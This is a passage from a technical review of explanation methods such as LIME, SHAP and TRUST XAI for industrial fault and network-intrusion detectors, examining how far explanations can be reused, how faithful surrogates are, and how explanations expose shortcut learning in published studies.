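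A replacement sensor that reads 3 °C high has a similar effect, except that the shift is sudden and also affects the model. LIME may then faithfully attribute the alarm to temperature when the real cause is the sensor's calibration. In a new operating mode, every reading can lie within its own range while the combination is new, such as a high motor current at a low speed. Checking each sensor's minimum and maximum won't detect this, so the engineer also needs to measure the distance from the new sample to the nearest reference record.

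Evidence on how fast explanations go out of date is scarce. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied card-fraud data in time order with an isolation forest, a model that flags records it can easily separate from the rest. The explanations came from ExIFFI, which reads the forest's internal paths. Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked features with their training medians and measured how far the anomaly score moved. For an unchanged model, this effect was 9% smaller in the last of four later periods than in the first. (The medians were also getting older, which may account for part of the decline.)

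After Ozechi retrained the model, the features that had explained the old model's score for a transaction had 72% to 77% as much effect as freshly chosen ones, and about 14 to 16 times as much as random ones. The old explanations were still a useful hint about the new model, but not an accurate account of it. LIME explanations for plant data could hold up better or worse, particularly after an abrupt change such as a new sensor.

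Operators can also monitor the explanations themselves for changes, such as a sensor that suddenly appears in most top-five lists. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found LIME and SHAP about equally good at detecting shifts this way. According to the paper, SHAP is preferable because LIME is slower and its unstable explanations can cause false alarms.

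### A test procedure for the plant

An engineer can test reuse with logs that the plant already has:

1. Sort the records by time and set aside the later ones. Also set aside all records from a few machines. The model must not have trained on any of the records set aside.
2. Explain about 100 alarms and 100 normal readings from the remaining records. Store each surrogate's intercept, all its coefficients and the bin edges.
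3. For each record set aside, note which features are still in the stored bins, compute the surrogate's output, and subtract the model's output. The plant has usually logged the model's output already, so this takes no new queries.
4. Plot the error against distance, such as the number of features that left their bins. Use separate plots for later records from the same machines, records from other machines over the same period, and later records from other machines.
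5. Make fresh explanations for some of the same records and plot their errors too.

The separate plots show whether time or the change of machine does more damage. Results for one group of machines might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Features that left their bins | Average error, stored explanation | 95% of errors are below | Average error, fresh explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
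| 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 3 or more | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

If an error of 0.15 is acceptable, the plant could reuse an explanation when at most one feature has left its bin. Fresh explanations stay accurate at every distance, so the larger errors at greater distances come from reuse, not from LIME itself. If the errors in both columns had risen together, a new explanation would not have helped.

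The engineer should set the limit using half of the records and check it on the other half. If 59 independent records within the limit all have errors below the tolerated level, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such records do. A limit that only just meets that target will usually fail this check, so the engineer should leave some margin. The stored explanations' coverage is the share of later alarms that fall within the limit. If coverage is only 3%, storing the explanations is hardly worthwhile. The same test works for a reusable explainer such as TRUST XAI, which its developers also tried on unseen data.

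A single distance limit is crude because an explanation may still hold after a large change in one sensor but fail after a small change in another. On artificial data with ten features, Havasi and colleagues' boxes covered 53% of the records in the input's own cluster, while a sphere around the input covered 0.5%. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) recommends examining surrogates at a range of scales instead of assuming that one is right. A plant could at least set a separate limit for each of the most important sensors.

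The stored explanations should expire whenever the plant retrains the model, replaces a sensor or adds an operating mode. The system should compute a new explanation for any reading beyond the limit. If the reading is also outside the reference range, the raw value shown next to its permitted limits will help the operator more than a default LIME chart.

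## TRUST XAI: a reusable explainer tested on industrial network data

LIME starts over for every record, even if it has just explained a nearly identical one. Zolanvari and colleagues considered this impractical for network security, where records arrive in large numbers and operators need answers quickly. Their alternative, TRUST (Transparency Relying Upon Statistical Theory), is a global surrogate. It builds a single statistical model of how the explained model assigns labels, then applies it to every later record.

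### How TRUST works

TRUST needs the explained model's training records and the labels that the model gives them, whether or not those labels are correct. For a detector that sorts traffic into "normal" and "attack", the procedure is:

1. Separate the training records by predicted label.
2. For each label, combine the features into factors. A factor is a weighted sum of features such as packet rate, byte count and connection time.
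3. Measure how much each factor reveals about the label, and keep the best few.
4. For each of these factors, fit one probability curve to the records labelled "attack" and another to those labelled "normal".
5. For a new record, compute the factors and choose the label whose curves make these values most likely.

Factor analysis usually ranks factors by how much of the variation in the data they account for. That would be a mistake here. Suppose packet size varies widely, but in the same way in both classes, while connection time varies little but is always shorter during attacks. Packet size accounts for most of the variation, yet only connection time separates the classes. TRUST therefore ranks each factor F by its mutual information with the label y:

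MI(y, F) = H(y) − H(y | F)

H(y) is the entropy of the labels, which measures how uncertain a random record's label is. H(y | F) is the uncertainty left after learning the factor's value. If 7.3% of records are attacks, H(y) is 0.38 bits, so a factor that fully determined the label would score 0.38 and an irrelevant one would score 0.

Each probability curve is a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of several bell curves with different centres, widths and heights. This suits a class like "attack", because floods and scans may produce separate humps. The researchers tried up to 20 bell curves for each of the two classes and kept the pair of counts that best separated the labels. To save time, they divided the 20-by-20 grid of pairs into 16 blocks, tested the centre of each, then tested all 25 pairs in the best block. This was more than ten times faster than testing all 400 pairs. The grid grows exponentially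 with the number of classes, as Zolanvari and colleagues acknowledge. With "normal" and four types of attack, it would have 3.2 million combinations.

The score for a class is a weighted sum of log-likelihoods:

score(class) = Σ wᵢ · log pᵢ(rᵢ | class)

Here rᵢ is the record's value for factor i, pᵢ is the height of the class's curve at that value, and wᵢ is the factor's mutual information, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. With two factors, a record might score as follows:

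| | Attack | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood for factor 1 (weight 0.6) | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Log-likelihood for factor 2 (weight 0.4) | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Weighted sum | −2.2 | −2.4 |

TRUST would label this record an attack, but the weighted sum isn't the likelihood of the whole record. If the factors are independent, as the method assumes, that likelihood comes from the unweighted sum, which is −5.0 for an attack and −4.5 for normal traffic, so the label would be "normal". The score also ignores how common each class is. It works as a voting rule, and a plant should not read it as the probability of an attack.

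### The water-tank data and two older datasets

The industrial data come from a laboratory model of a water-treatment process. Zolanvari (2021), in *Addressing Pragmatic Challenges in Utilizing AI for Security of Industrial IoT*, describes a tank with two level sensors, a turbidity sensor, a valve and two pumps. When the water reaches the upper sensor, a controller stops the filling pump, opens the valve and starts the draining pump. The researchers recorded about 53 hours of network traffic while attacking the system. In one attack, they rewrote the controller's registers so that a green light came on while the water was cloudy.

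The 41 features are properties of network flows, such as ports, packet counts and delays between packets. They include no water levels or turbidity readings, so an explanation can point to unusual traffic but not to the state of the tank.

The model being explained was a small neural network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. The researchers trained it separately on each dataset, using 80% of the records, and tested it on the rest.

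| Dataset | Records | Attacks | Features | Network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank (WUSTL-IIoT) | 1,194,464 | 87,016 (7%) | 41 | 99.98% |
| NSL-KDD | 125,973 | 58,630 (47%) | 40 | 99.24% |
| UNSW | 65,535 | 45,015 (69%) | 41 | 97.77% |

Only the water-tank data are industrial. Dobler, Hellwig and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and characterisation of malicious industrial network traffic datasets*, list 32 industrial collections, which include the water-tank data but neither of the others. They add that NSL-KDD dates from before 2010 and might be considered outdated. (The UNSW file has exactly as many records as fit below a header row in the old Excel format, so it may be a truncated part of a larger collection.)

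TRUST gave the same label as the network for 98% of unseen records on average. The average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 100% for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing, was 90.89%. On 8,000 test records, TRUST with five factors agreed with the network more often than LIME did on two of the datasets. On UNSW, LIME agreed with the network on 94.86% of records and TRUST on 93.76%, a difference of 88 records. Zolanvari and colleagues expect that TRUST would beat LIME on every dataset if it used more factors, but they don't report that comparison.

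### When the speed pays off

On an ordinary laptop, TRUST took 212.65 seconds to handle 8,000 NSL-KDD records, including the time to build the model from 100,778 training records with eight factors. LIME took almost 25 times as long, nearly an hour and a half, or about two-thirds of a second per record.

The speed ratio depends on the number of records. TRUST spends almost all of its time building the model and very little labelling each new record. At LIME's speed in this test, the two methods would take the same time to explain about 320 records. LIME would be about three times faster for 100 records, and TRUST about 250 times faster for 80,000.

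The fleet of 200 pumps in the earlier example raises an alarm every five seconds on average, so it would reach 320 alarms in under half an hour. A plant with ten alarms a day would need about a month. The count also restarts whenever the plant retrains the model, because Zolanvari and colleagues say the explainer must then be rebuilt.

LIME's settings matter too, but the paper doesn't report how many samples LIME used. It describes LIME as drawing samples from a normal distribution fitted to the record, which isn't the lime package's default. The outputs also differed, with LIME producing a list of feature coefficients for each of the 8,000 records and TRUST producing a label and a few likelihoods.

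### What 98% agreement measures

A high score is easy to reach on the water-tank data, because an explainer that always answered "normal" would agree with the network on 92.7% of the test records. Zolanvari warns about this problem when evaluating intrusion detectors, so the team also reports the MCC, which gives no credit for a constant answer. If TRUST agreed with the network on exactly 98% of the water-tank records, and all its errors were attacks flagged by the network that TRUST called normal, it would contradict the network on 27% of the flagged records, and the MCC would be 0.84.

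The attack class is itself uneven, with about 90% of its records coming from denial-of-service floods, which swamp a device with traffic. An explainer that recognised only the floods and called everything else normal would match the true labels on 99.3% of the data. Command injection, in which the attacker takes over the pumps and valve, makes up 0.31% of the attack records, and backdoor attacks make up 0.25%. A random test set would contain about 100 records from the two combined. TRUST could get all of them wrong and lower its score by only 0.04 percentage points.

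This is a known weakness of average scores for global surrogates. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that a surrogate's agreement with the model it explains could differ from the average by up to 13.5 percentage points for some subgroups, so an engineer should ask how often TRUST agrees with its model on each type of attack.

Label agreement is also an odd test for LIME, because its users already have the model's label and want to know what produced it. For the hot pump, LIME identified the right two sensors, but its surrogate returned 0.47 instead of 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, that explanation would count as an error and score below one that identified the wrong sensors but returned 0.6.

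For the same reason, the 98% doesn't show that TRUST's explanations are correct. During a flood, packet rate and byte count rise together. If the network relied only on packet rate, a statistical model built on byte count could still reproduce nearly all its labels. LIME can separate the two because it changes them independently. TRUST never queries the network on altered records, so it can't determine which of two linked features the network uses.

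One check is to compare feature attributions for the surrogate with those for the original model, a measure that *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) calls internal fidelity. Zolanvari and colleagues do not report this comparison.

When TRUST's label differs from the network's, TRUST explains a label that the network didn't output. With five factors, this happened for about 500 of the 8,000 UNSW records. The network mislabeled only 2.2% of the UNSW test set, so most of these mismatches must have come from TRUST's errors in reproducing the network's labels.

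A surrogate can also agree closely with a model and still predict the true outcomes less accurately. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but its R² on the actual costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs. Plant operators who prefer TRUST's statistical form could likewise fit the same curves to the true labels. If the result detected attacks as well as the network does, they could use it as the detector and would need no separate explainer.

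### Are the factors independent?

Factors that are orthogonal and have no covariance can still depend on each other, although Zolanvari and colleagues give these properties as the reason that TRUST's factors are independent. For example, if a reading x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, its correlation with x² is zero, but x determines x² completely. If two factors carry the same information in this way, TRUST counts it twice, reducing the influence of the other factors.

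The published algorithm may not even produce uncorrelated factors. It derives them from a table of squared correlations, whereas a method that guarantees uncorrelated factors would use the correlations themselves. For three readings with correlations of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, projecting the data onto the resulting directions leaves a correlation of 0.39 between two of the factors. (The team's code may differ from the published listing.)

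A more serious problem is how TRUST ranks the separate factors for each class. It pools the first factor of the attack records with the first factor of the normal ones, although these can be different combinations of features. If one mostly measures packet counts and the other mostly connection times, the pooled values will differ by label even where the traffic doesn't. It is also unclear which class's factors the researchers used for a new record. If they used those of the class the network had predicted, they would have revealed the network's prediction to the explainer and inflated the agreement score.

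Label agreement can still be good despite these problems, because a classifier can pick the right label from badly estimated likelihoods. The bad estimates matter more when an operator reads the likelihoods as an explanation.

### From a factor back to a sensor

Zolanvari and colleagues argue that TRUST is easier to understand than LIME because more people have studied statistics than machine learning. They assume a user who knows basic AI, mathematics and statistics, and who looks at two curves to see which is higher at the record's value. That comparison is simple, but LIME's usual surrogate is a linear regression, which most statistics students learn long before the mixtures of Gaussians that TRUST uses.

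The larger difficulty is that the curves describe factors rather than individual features. In the researchers' demonstration, TRUST reduced six NSL-KDD records, each with 40 features, to four factors. Two factors each pointed to the wrong label for a different record, but the combined score was right for all six. An operator would learn that factor 1 looks more like an attack than like normal traffic, but not which port or device to check, because factor 1 can mix all 40 features. Similarly, a factor that mixed a pump's motor current, winding temperature and flow wouldn't show what to inspect. Displaying each feature's contribution to the factor would help, but the demonstration doesn't go beyond the likelihoods.

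TRUST is better suited to showing which class of past records a new record resembles. The likelihoods could also show when the record resembles neither class. As published, TRUST always picks the class with the higher score, so scores of −40 and −45 give the same result as −2 and −7. A plant could set a minimum score and display "unlike any training record" when both scores fall below it.

### Later work

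No independent replication of TRUST seems to have appeared. *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (2021) repeats the 98% figure and the advantage over LIME, and *A Survey on XAI for 5G and Beyond Security* (2022) and *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2023) summarise the original results. All three are surveys and add no new evidence. The water-tank data are public, and researchers still cite them, for example in *ACORN-IDS* (2026), a paper on detecting new kinds of attack. It would therefore be fairly easy to rerun the test and report LIME's settings and the agreement for each attack type.

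*ExplainReduce* (2025), which isn't based on TRUST, also produces reusable explanations. It starts with many local surrogates and selects a small set that can replace them all. It could suit operators better than TRUST because each selected surrogate can keep its coefficients for named features.

A plant could also combine a global explainer with a local one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting where local and global surrogates disagree and marking the regions where the global one is unreliable. The system could use TRUST to label every record and run LIME only where TRUST contradicts the model or gives both classes a very low score. At the rate measured on UNSW, TRUST would contradict the model on about 500 of 8,000 records. At the speed measured on NSL-KDD, LIME would take under six minutes to explain those records, compared with almost an hour and a half for all 8,000.

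## What published industrial applications have shown

Most published industrial studies build a detector or a fault predictor, then add LIME or SHAP to show why it raised an alarm. TRUST XAI is an exception because it is a new explanation method. The six studies compared below, five of them from 2025 and 2026, cover network attacks, jet engines, ventilation units and aircraft. Most report that the explanations make sense, but only two tested them in any way.

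### Intrusion detection

Mishra et al. (2026), in *Explainable deep learning with CNN-LSTM and LIME for securing IIoT ecosystems*, combined a convolutional network, which picks out local patterns, with an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step. The combined model classifies network flows as "attack" or "benign". Despite the paper's title, the data come from CICIDS2017, a general benchmark of simulated office-type traffic, not from an industrial plant.

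The model classified 96.3% of the test flows correctly. It also flagged 2.8% of the benign flows, or about 28,000 false alarms per million. Operators would need a quick way to dismiss those, and an explanation might provide one.

Mishra et al. show LIME charts for three attacks. In all three, the strongest evidence for an attack is "Idle Std ≤ 0.00", where "Idle Std" measures how much the pauses within a flow vary. They interpret this as unusual idleness. But they had scaled every feature to a median of 0, so if LIME's reference data had the same median, at least half of all flows met this condition, while only 36% of the test set were attacks. Such a low value was therefore probably ordinary, and could have indicated an attack only in combination with other features. A linear surrogate can't show such combinations.

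They also write that LIME supported a separate statistical ranking of the features. Eight of the top 15 features in that ranking are packet-length measurements, but the description of the three charts mentions none of them.

In *Explainable AI-Driven Threat Detection and Response for Industrial IoT*, Khandan, Beyazgul and colleagues (2025) at Manchester Metropolitan University merged two datasets from industrial testbeds. One is the water-tank data used to test TRUST XAI, and the other is X-IIoTID, which has about 821,000 records of network traffic, device resources and logs. They removed addresses, ports and timestamps, compressed the remaining features into about 30 combined ones, and trained a random forest to recognise four types of attack.

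The forest reached 97% accuracy but did worse on injection attacks, with a reported F1 score of 0.55. (F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of attacks detected. The reported precision of 0.99 and recall of 0.78 would give an F1 of 0.87, so at least one of the three figures is wrong.)

For a denial-of-service attack, LIME ranked the processor's workload and the share of bytes sent by the source near the top. Both are consistent with a flood of traffic. But the chart names original measurements, while the forest took the combined features as inputs. The paper doesn't explain how LIME got from the combined features to the original measurements, so it is unclear which model the chart describes.

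One of the SHAP charts has a similar problem. Khandan and colleagues interpret a fall from 0.18 to 0 in the malware chart as the model moving away from "non-attack" and towards "malware". SHAP's starting value is the average output for a class, and in their chart for a normal record, the starting value for "normal" is 0.579. The two charts therefore can't both show the "normal" class unless they came from different models or background data. The malware chart may show the probability of some other class falling to zero, which would be much weaker evidence of malware.

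Researchers at Birmingham City University and elsewhere applied LIME and SHAP to decision trees and logistic regressions, which people can already read (Wang, Azad and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing AI transparency in IoT intrusion detection using explainable AI techniques*). They argue that the methods can deepen people's understanding even of transparent models. Such models are also good for testing faithfulness, because explanations can be checked against the model itself, but they interpret the trees' LIME charts without comparing them with the paths through the trees.

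The paper's interpretations show how easy it is to find a plausible explanation for any feature. One input in the UNSW-NB15 dataset is a flag for whether a flow's source and destination have the same address and port. The flag ranked high in the LIME charts for both a benign flow and an attack. The paper describes matching addresses as a sign of stable, legitimate communication in the first case and as something attackers exploit in the second.

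In another case, Wang and colleagues misinterpret a SHAP chart for the logistic regression. The chart starts and ends at log-odds of about −7.43, and they conclude that the record lies close to the boundary between the classes, but that boundary is at log-odds of 0. A value of −7.43 corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%, so the model was almost certain of its classification. The contributions cancelled out because the record's score was close to the average.

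Loi, Canavese and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP happens*, trained a random forest on 27 million flows from a laboratory network of 105 devices, leaving out addresses and ports. Its accuracy was 95.8%, but 60% of the flows belonged to one easily recognised attack. The three attacks that Loi and colleagues chose to explain were much harder. These percentages follow from their table of correct and incorrect predictions:

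| Attack explained | Attack flows that the forest recognised | Flows with this label that were right |
|---|---|---|
| ICMP flood | 48% | 28% |
| ICMP fragmentation | 53% | 42% |
| Mirai GREETH flood | 47% | 33% |

An ICMP flood overwhelms a device with ping messages. SHAP attributed the forest's decision mainly to very short gaps between packets, which Loi and colleagues describe as expected. When the forest applied the ICMP label wrongly, it was most often to two other kinds of flood, which also send packets in quick succession. The same explanation would probably look just as sensible on those wrong alarms, so an operator deciding how to respond would learn more from the 28% figure than from the SHAP chart.

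### Engines, ventilation and aircraft

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, tested explanations more thoroughly than any of the intrusion studies above. They trained three types of neural network on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated data on turbofan engines, to predict how many flight cycles an engine had left. They didn't use LIME, and they skipped kernel SHAP because a window contains too many separate readings. Instead, they compared three ways of scoring each reading:

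- Occlusion replaces a few neighbouring readings with zeros and measures how far the prediction moves.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each reading along a path from a baseline to the input.
- Attention weights come from inside one type of network, the Transformer. As used here, they could pick out a moment but not a sensor.

When Nguyen and colleagues zeroed the 20% of readings that each method ranked most important, the predicted life changed by about 35 cycles for occlusion and Integrated Gradients, and by 13 for attention. They conclude that engineers shouldn't use attention weights to single out a sensor. The size of the gap is less certain, because they tested attention on a different network from the other two methods. The test also favours occlusion, which itself replaces readings with zeros. They don't report what happens when randomly chosen readings are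 zeroed.

The most useful result for a plant is that retraining can change which sensors rank as important. Adding a little noise to the sensors hardly changed the rankings (correlation 0.98), but training the same type of network again from a different random start lowered the correlation to 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. A maintenance team could therefore see a different list of important sensors after a routine update, even if the engine had not changed.

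For the three engines closest to failure, Integrated Gradients gave the most weight to five sensors, including pressure and temperature channels. Nguyen and colleagues link these sensors to the high-pressure compressor, the part that wears out in the simulation. This link is encouraging, but they treat the charts as illustrations rather than evidence, and no engineer reviewed them.

*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) tested three explanation methods on known faults. The researchers labelled the measurements to blame for each anomaly and scored the methods against those labels. One case came from a unit that controls the airflow to part of a building. Its temperature sensor failed intermittently, and the airflow rose well above its set level during business hours. The anomaly detector for this case had learned from 203 similar units. A second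 detector had learned from earlier flights of one aircraft.

Both LIME and SHAP had significantly larger errors than Integrated Gradients. The paper suggests this is because Integrated Gradients follows the whole path from the anomaly to the nearest normal point instead of relying on a local approximation. But Integrated Gradients needs access to the model's gradients, so a plant can't use it on a vendor's model that it can only query.

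The table compares the six studies. "New samples" refers to whether the researchers applied an explanation to records other than the one it came from.

| Study | Data and model | What the researchers explained | What they learned | Stability | Faithfulness | New samples | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra et al. | Simulated office-type traffic; CNN-LSTM | Three attacks, with LIME | Variation in idle time ranked first each time | No | No | No | No |
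| Khandan and colleagues | Two industrial testbeds; random forest | Single records, with LIME and SHAP; whole model, with SHAP | Traffic volume and processor load pointed to a flood | No | No | No | Only for an added chatbot |
| Wang and colleagues | Two general traffic benchmarks; trees and logistic regression | Single records, with LIME and SHAP; whole models, with SHAP | Packet sizes, ports and an address flag ranked high | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
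| Loi and colleagues | Laboratory network of connected devices; random forest | Three attacks, with SHAP | Packet timing and size ranked high | No | No | No | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated jet engines; three neural networks | Predicted remaining life, without LIME or SHAP | Rankings changed after retraining | Yes | Yes, by deletion | No | No |
| *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* | Airflow units and an aircraft; anomaly detectors | Known anomalies, with LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients | LIME and SHAP blamed the wrong measurements more often | None reported | Comparison with fault labels instead | None reported | None reported |

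### Comparing explanations with known attacks

Comparing an explanation with fault labels shows whether it identifies the right component, which matters to an operator looking for a fault, but doesn't test its faithfulness to the model. The SWaT water-treatment data are useful for this comparison because the record of each attack shows which component the attacker manipulated.

*ShaTS* (2025) used them to compare ordinary SHAP with a version that assigns Shapley values to groups of readings, such as those from one sensor or one process stage. The table shows which component received the largest share of the attribution in each of three attacks.

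| Attacked component | Top component, ShaTS | Top component, ordinary SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Valve MV101 | Level sensor LIT101 (31%) | Flow sensor FIT101 (17%) |
| Pump P102 | Pump P102 (82%) | Pump P102 (12%) |
| Valve MV504 | Pressure sensor PIT502 (14%) | Flow sensor FIT101 (20%) |

Both methods identified the pump, although ordinary SHAP spread importance so widely that an operator might have missed it. Neither ranked an attacked valve first. For MV101, both highlighted sensors in the same stage, which measure the valve's effect on the water. For MV504, ordinary SHAP gave the most weight to the wrong stage of the plant, while ShaTS gave the most weight to the correct one.

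Results also vary widely from one attack to the next. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the method's top three included all the attacked components for seven of 24 SWaT attacks, some of the components for another seven, and none for the remaining ten. Showing only one of the seven successes would have made the method look much more reliable. *ASTRO* (2026), which describes another water-system detector, presents the SHAP chart of a single confirmed attack to confirm that its model located the attack correctly.

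Attacks on several components at once seem to be even harder. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) reports that its method was more accurate than LIME and SHAP, especially for those attacks.

### Finding shortcuts

So far, the best practical use of explanations has been to find shortcuts. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that predicts the label in one dataset but wouldn't in real use, such as the address of the only machine that launched attacks in a laboratory. The model can then score close to 100% on a test set that has the same pattern. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages was one such shortcut.

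*SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods in computer security, describes a model trained on the CTU-13 network traffic dataset that classed a malicious flow as benign. SHAP showed that the model relied heavily on the destination port, 3389, which is used for remote desktop connections. In the training data, mostly benign machines had used that port, so the model had learned to treat it as a sign of benign traffic, which would have helped an attacker who connected by remote desktop.

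The choice of explanation method also mattered. For one false alarm from the same data, SHAP gave the connection-state feature great weight, while LIME gave it almost none. The feature's suspicious values appeared almost exclusively in malicious training samples. A team using only LIME might not have examined that feature.

Explanations of a whole model can also reveal shortcuts. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) fitted decision trees to published security models and found shortcuts and spurious correlations in them.

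Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, measured how much such quirks can affect a score. Their dataset contains 3.6 million flows between connected devices. Its creators recorded each type of attack in a separate period, so the time of a flow is nearly enough to identify its label. Roy and Minu trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, on different sets of inputs and tested it on recording sessions left out of training. They scored it by averaging the F1 scores for attack and benign traffic.

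| Inputs | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Flow behaviour, such as packet sizes and timing | 92.6% |
| Behaviour, ports and application details | 88.1% |
| Behaviour, ports, application details and addresses | 88.4% |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.3% |

Adding timestamps to the model's input raised its detection rate from 36% to 99.5% for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker secretly relays traffic between two devices. The improvement came almost entirely from learning when the attack took place, which would not help the model detect attacks on any later date.

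It is less clear how much the model relied on the addresses. One machine sent 99.5% of the non-spoofing attack flows, so the model could have used its address as a shortcut, but removing the addresses changed the overall score by only 0.3 points. They may have mattered for one rare attack, DNS beaconing, in which infected devices hide messages to their controller among ordinary address lookups. The model detected 28% of these flows with all the inputs except timestamps and none with behavioural inputs alone. Roy and Minu attribute the drop to the missing address, but the behaviour-only model also lacked ports and application details, so the loss of any of these inputs could be responsible.

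They also compared two ways of dividing the data. With a random split, flows from one recording session end up in both the training and the test set. The random split raised the share of attacks detected by up to 14 percentage points, although false alarms rose too. Mishra et al. and Loi et al. divided their data 80:20 and do not mention separating it by session, so their scores may be too optimistic.

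Roy and Minu found these effects by retraining the model, without LIME or SHAP. LIME could have given them reason to suspect the effects earlier, but its default bins can hide a timestamp's influence, just as they blurred the 95 °C alarm threshold in the earlier example. If a model flags every flow from a period that covers 2% of the recording and lies within one quartile bin, the timestamp's coefficient is only about 0.08, even though the timestamp alone determines the alarm. The timestamp would still rank first if the model used nothing else, but features with larger coefficients could push it out of the top five. The surrogate's R² of about 0.06 would at least show that the explanation was incomplete.

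A practical search for shortcuts could go like this:

1. Explain a few dozen alarms and look for identifiers, ports, times, file names and anything else that describes the recording rather than the machine or the attack.
2. Check whether the suspicious values occur almost entirely in one class of the training data.
3. Swap those values between records and count how many of the model's outputs change.
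4. Retrain without the field and test on whole sessions, machines or periods that the new model hasn't seen.

Removing the obvious fields beforehand helps, but other shortcuts can remain. After Khandan and colleagues dropped the ports, the highest-ranked feature in their forest was the network service, which often carries much the same information. Maintenance data also contain shortcuts. Nguyen and colleagues had to leave out some columns of AI4I 2020, a machine-failure dataset, because those columns leaked the label. In the dairy-plant study, the measurement that defined the label was also an input.

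Finding a shortcut depends on someone being suspicious of a plausible feature. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Temporal Graph Learning with Digital Twin-Guided Adaptive Deception*, Haider, Shah and colleagues (2026) present one LIME chart for each of two traffic datasets as confirmation that their detector doesn't rely on incidental correlations. A chart can't confirm this by itself, because a faithful explanation ranks features by how much the detector relies on them, whether they are shortcuts or real signs of an attack.

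### When the data themselves are poorly understood

The Explainable Predictive Maintenance project, which had partners in Poland, Sweden, Portugal and France, argued that finding faults in models is too narrow an aim. Its position paper, *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?* (Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023), starts with how companies acquire their data. Many first install equipment that records as much as possible, then build storage, and only afterwards ask what the data are for. Bobek and colleagues call the resulting data a black box in their own right, because they are usually noisy, incomplete and unlabelled, and come without a written account of the processes that produced them.

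If a model predicts well from such data, it may have picked up something about the process that nobody at the plant has written down. On this view, the main purpose of an explanation is to give that knowledge to the experts, and debugging the model comes second. Bobek and colleagues set out four requirements for explanation methods:

- They should produce new knowledge, because repeating what experts already know only confirms it.
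- Knowledge should flow both ways, so that experts can say what they want explained and in how much detail.
- Experts should be able to check an explanation against what they know and dispute it.
- A plant should be able to act on the result, for example by changing a process or improving the model.

Bobek and colleagues take their examples from their project's industrial cases. On metro trains, rule-based methods could identify an abnormal sensor but not the root cause, so a maintenance team might repair the wrong part. In steelmaking, some models already include the physics of the process, but current explanation methods make little use of that knowledge to check their output. At wind farms, LIME could give different explanations for nearly identical readings, which would confuse a maintenance planner. Bobek and colleagues also object that the time needed to compute SHAP values grows exponentially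 with the number of features. That is true of the exact general method, but Loi and colleagues point to a much faster exact algorithm for tree models such as theirs.

The intrusion studies mostly judge an explanation by whether it looks familiar, which doesn't meet the position paper's requirement for new knowledge. Researchers who accept only expected features will learn nothing new about the plant. But an artefact can look like a discovery, as with the link between attacks and certain dates, which was new knowledge about Roy and Minu's dataset but useless outside it. Debugging therefore has to come first, especially where nobody understands the data well. After that, a surprising explanation is a reason to inspect a machine or collect more data. The position paper doesn't report testing whether experts learn more from explanations that meet its requirements.

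### What the studies leave untested

The missing tests are feasible. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, ran LIME ten times on each case. The explanations were very consistent for fault detection but varied more for a neural network's energy forecasts when a case lay near the boundary between two building types. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) scored LIME, SHAP and two other methods on faithfulness, robustness, complexity and reliability. Munilla and Khammas also did more than show example charts when they compared LIME and SHAP on botnet traffic.

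Tests on new samples are much rarer. None of the six studies in the table reports using one alarm's explanation to predict the model's output for a later alarm. None tracks its explanations in a working plant through a change of season, a replaced sensor or a new operating mode. They also don't report whether operators with the explanations made better decisions than those without them. Khandan and colleagues had people rate their chatbot's answers, but not the LIME and SHAP charts.

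The published charts are also too few to show how often an explanation looks sensible when the model is wrong, and most of them explain correct predictions. Mishra et al. had 2,473 false alarms and 2,666 missed attacks but explained only three attacks. Explaining 50 of each kind of error and 50 correct alarms would have taken little extra work. If "Idle Std ≤ 0.00" had topped the charts for the false alarms too, an operator would know not to treat it as a reason to believe an alarm.

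## Whether explanations help people trust the right predictions

An explanation can be stable, faithful and sensible without improving anyone's decisions. Only an experiment with people can show whether it improves them. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three such experiments in 2016, all about trust in a model rather than in a single prediction.

### The 2016 experiments

The first used the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. The researchers trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words from the data. They collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism to see how both versions would do in real use.

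| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | Accuracy on the new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

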